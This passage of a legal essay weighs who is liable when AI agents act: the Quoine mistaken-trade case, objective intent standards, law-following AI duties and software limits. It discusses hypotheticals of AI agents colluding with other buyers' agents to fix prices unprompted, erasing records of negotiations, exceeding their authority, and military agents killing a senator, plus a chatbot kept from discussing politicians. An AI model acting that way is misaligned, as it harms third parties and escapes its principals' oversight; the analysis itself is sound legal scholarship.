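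Even if engineers made an AI model give the same answer to the same prompt every time, its developer still might not know the answer in advance, so variation is probably not the main difficulty. Boonen's knowledge was useful evidence because he had picked the number 10 and could explain why.

Suppose B2C2 had instead told an AI agent to "keep quoting prices whatever happens", and the agent had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin itself. The model's developer had never heard of Quoine, the firm that adapted the model for trading had not thought about empty order lists, and the B2C2 employee who wrote the instruction did not mention a price. None of them knew that only a mistaken buyer would accept the offer, and their combined knowledge did not include that fact either.

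A test based on people's actual knowledge would therefore reward companies for learning little about their agents. The majority's test reduces this problem by also covering what a programmer ought to have known, but if Quoine relied on that, it would also have to prove unconscionable conduct. Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents because it does not require anyone to have foreseen the trade. Unlike B2C2's program, an agent might also identify a price as absurd and write this down before trading. A court would then have to decide whether that note counted as knowledge and, if so, whose knowledge it was.

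### Objective standards for people

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would make much of this inquiry unnecessary. Their argument has four premises:

1. Current AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do.
2. If liability depends on intent, people may escape it by using AI.
3. Courts already deal with minds they cannot inspect. They either presume an intention or compare behaviour with an objective standard, such as reasonable care.
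4. The best reasons to require proof of a real state of mind are to protect human liberty and to avoid deterring valuable conduct. Programs have no liberty to protect and cannot be deterred by fear.

They conclude that courts should presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use the program should have to take reasonable care. The investor could then win by showing that a reasonable founder would have read the pitch. A bill introduced in the US Senate in December 2023 took a similar approach to breaches of securities law involving AI. It would have removed the need to prove a guilty state of mind, but excused anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

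Ayres and Balkin propose attributing intentions to software, but only as a legal device. They write that humans are "always the real parties in interest", and humans would have to pay. Desai and Riedl still accuse them of treating software as human because of this proposal.

The fourth premise is easier to challenge. The company that runs a chatbot fears lawsuits, even though the chatbot does not. American law lets politicians win defamation cases only if they prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. This keeps the fear of being sued from silencing people. A company liable for mere carelessness might stop its chatbot from discussing politicians' misconduct at all.

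Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests do not justify a more lenient standard, since courts do not excuse a deliberate lie just because someone wanted to hear it. This does not address the worry that a cautious company would suppress true statements. A better reply is that their standard requires reasonable care, not perfection. A company that tested its chatbot, filtered out invented crimes and responded to new problems could meet its duty and still let people ask about politicians.

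### Duties for the agent itself

O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing duties directly on AI agents and, at least where the stakes are high, requiring people to design agents that obey them. Such an agent, which they call a "law-following AI", would work for its principal but refuse to break the law, as a human employee should.

O'Keefe and colleagues observe that capable agents could commit many of the crimes and other wrongs that humans commit with computers. Punishment afterwards may not be enough, because illegal acts can be hard to detect or trace, companies can arrange to have too little money to pay, and governments are often immune from lawsuits. They are most concerned about governments. In one of their examples, an American president orders a team of military AI agents to kill a senator, an order that a human soldier would have a duty to disobey. The agents hack the senator's self-driving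 campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI models can read laws as written, so programmers need not translate them into code, which earlier writers doubted was possible. In tests they cite, GPT-4 (2023) applied legal rules to facts correctly about 82% of the time, and models have improved a great deal since. But an agent that understands the law may still break it, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not expect agents to follow the law by default.

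Their next premise is that a legislature could give agents duties without rights, which fits the bundle view of personhood. They reply to the objection that an agent is only a tool by imagining a knife that could detect an imminent murder and retract its blade. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but they argue that it would be reasonable to require this one to retract its blade.

They suggest several ways to apply rules about states of mind to an agent:

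- Courts could treat an agent as knowing whatever information was in its input. The start-up's agent would then have "known" that there were 600 customers.
- Courts could use the agent's written reasoning as evidence, although this may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.
- Researchers may learn to identify a model's goals and expectations from its internal workings.
- A legislature could drop the mental requirement for agents, so that an agent would break the rule simply by making a false statement to obtain money.

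In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) take a related approach, developing factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They argue that this achieves what supporters of AI personhood want in practice without making the AI a person.

#### Real duties or an imagined human

A simpler way to decide whether an agent has broken the law is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the "Fictive Approach" and contrasts it with the "Actual Approach" of writing duties for AI. The Fictive Approach needs no new legal category, and lawmakers already use it. Kolt points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both refer to conduct by AI models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

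O'Keefe prefers actual duties in some cases, mainly because agents can do things no human can. If an agent made 400 copies of itself, negotiated with 400 sellers at once and then erased its memory of the talks, a court that imagined a human doing this would have to decide whether to imagine one person or 400, and whether the erasure was like destroying documents or like forgetting. The fictive approach also cannot support a rule written only for AI, since no human could break it. Finally, an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, so a similar rule for agents would work more naturally if agents had duties of their own.

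These are good reasons to write rules specifically for AI, but they do not show that the agent itself must owe the duty. A legislature could, for example, forbid companies to let their agents erase records of negotiations. The software's actions would trigger the rule, but the company would owe the duty. O'Keefe's point about employers is stronger, although a legislature could also address it by making companies liable for specified acts of their agents.

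Critics worry that giving duties to software would draw attention away from the people responsible for it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that calling an agent an actor makes clear that its developer has created and released a new kind of actor. They would also impose duties on people. For example, developers might have to take reasonable care to make agents law-following, or companies that deploy agents might be strictly liable (liable regardless of fault) if the agents are not. The reply is convincing only if the law imposes duties on both agents and people, because an agent without assets could not pay for its own breaches.

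### Limits built into software

Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to govern software with rules made for humans. Agency law requires an agent to agree to act for someone, which software does not do, and software does not fear being sued. A model may receive negative scores for bad answers during training, but Desai and Riedl warn against interpreting these as pain or punishment. They would therefore use agency law to identify problems, such as agents that exceed their authority or serve someone else's interests, and look to computer science for ways to prevent them.

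One solution is the application programming interface, or API, through which one program sends requests to another. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain warned that an agent might order a thousand pizzas. Desai and Riedl reply that an agent can't buy anything unless the seller's system accepts the order, and that online shops have long experience of checking orders and payments remotely. Developers can also train agents to put the user's interests first, and require them to explain their actions early enough for the user to stop or correct them. In the start-up's case, developers could have required the agent to show the founder the source of each figure before it sent the pitch.

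Some of these limits are stronger than anything the law can impose on a human. An employee can hide a conflict of interest, but a company can block an agent from the payment system until it has reported to its user. Their point about penalties is a weaker objection to Ayres and Balkin's proposal, which would impose liability on people.

Technical limits do not compensate anyone when they fail, and a dishonest user can switch them off. If the founder wanted to deceive investors, a list of sources would only show the founder which figures to hide. Desai and Riedl respond that they want to combine software design with existing law and commercial institutions, not replace them. Courts would still have to decide what the founder knew, so the proposal would reduce the number of cases like the investor's but would not make the remaining ones easier to resolve.

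### Three buyers and one maximum price

PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a case that would test all three approaches. A company tells a purchasing agent to find the lowest price, and the agent agrees with other buyers' agents on a maximum price.

Suppose three furniture makers each buy 10,000 sheets of plywood a month at $50. Their agents exchange messages and agree to pay no more than $45. No human asked for this or knows about it. If sales stay the same, the suppliers lose $150,000 a month.

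The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including agreements among buyers to hold prices down. It allows each company to decide independently to pay $45, even if they all do. The suppliers would therefore have to prove an agreement, and could then usually recover three times their losses.

A court might well hold the furniture makers liable for damages, even though courts often describe an agreement as a meeting of minds and no human minds met here. A company that buys plywood through contracts its agent makes without review could hardly deny that the agent can also make a forbidden agreement. A criminal case would be harder because prosecutors generally have to prove intent.

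| Approach | What the suppliers would need to prove | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Objective standards | The agents' messages amounted to an agreement, with the intention presumed, or someone failed to take reasonable care to prevent one | The furniture makers, and perhaps the AI supplier if it designed the agents badly |
| Duties for agents | The agents broke a duty not to fix prices, and the law makes someone answer for the breach | The furniture makers, or a developer that failed to make the agents law-following |
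| Software design | Whatever existing competition law requires | Whoever is liable under existing law, probably the furniture makers |

Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the furniture makers might argue that they had taken reasonable care, for example by telling their agents never to discuss prices with other buyers. A court that accepted this defence would treat them better than companies with human buyers. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction for taking part in a boycott of suppliers, although the company had told its human purchasing agent to stay out of it. Ayres and Balkin say that replacing a human with an AI should not generally reduce a company's duty of care. If courts followed that principle here, good instructions would not excuse the furniture makers.

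A law-following agent would refuse to join the agreement, which would be better for the suppliers than a lawsuit. But it would need good judgment, because competition law often allows small businesses to buy jointly to get a discount. Refusing every joint purchase would cost its principal money, and accepting too many could expose the principal to claims for triple damages.

Desai and Riedl's approach offers the simplest precaution, which is to let the agents contact suppliers but not one another. On its own, their proposal to train agents in loyalty could make matters worse, because the lower price would benefit the agent's principal. But agency law also requires agents to avoid conduct that could damage the principal's business, and a developer could train for that too.

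PYMNTS expects a company in this position to have a separate dispute with its AI supplier over who should have prevented the agreement. Ayres and Balkin would make each business's duty depend on its role in producing the system. If the supplier had designed the agents to look for savings by cooperating with other buyers' agents, it should probably bear much of the loss. If a furniture maker had switched off a warning about contact with competitors, its claim against the supplier would be much weaker.

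All three approaches work less well if the agents never exchange messages. Suppose the furniture makers' agents all use the same AI model, and each refuses to pay more than $45 because it predicts that the others, being nearly identical, will refuse too. The suppliers lose just as much, but there is probably no agreement under the Sherman Act, and presuming that each agent intended the low price would not create one. Blocking messages would not help either. It is also hard to imagine human buyers in the same position, because they cannot predict one another so reliably.

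A legislature could forbid agents to base their bids on what copies of the same model are likely to do, or require companies to take reasonable care that their agents do not. Either rule would be hard to enforce, because buyers who compete honestly for the same plywood also tend to pay similar prices.
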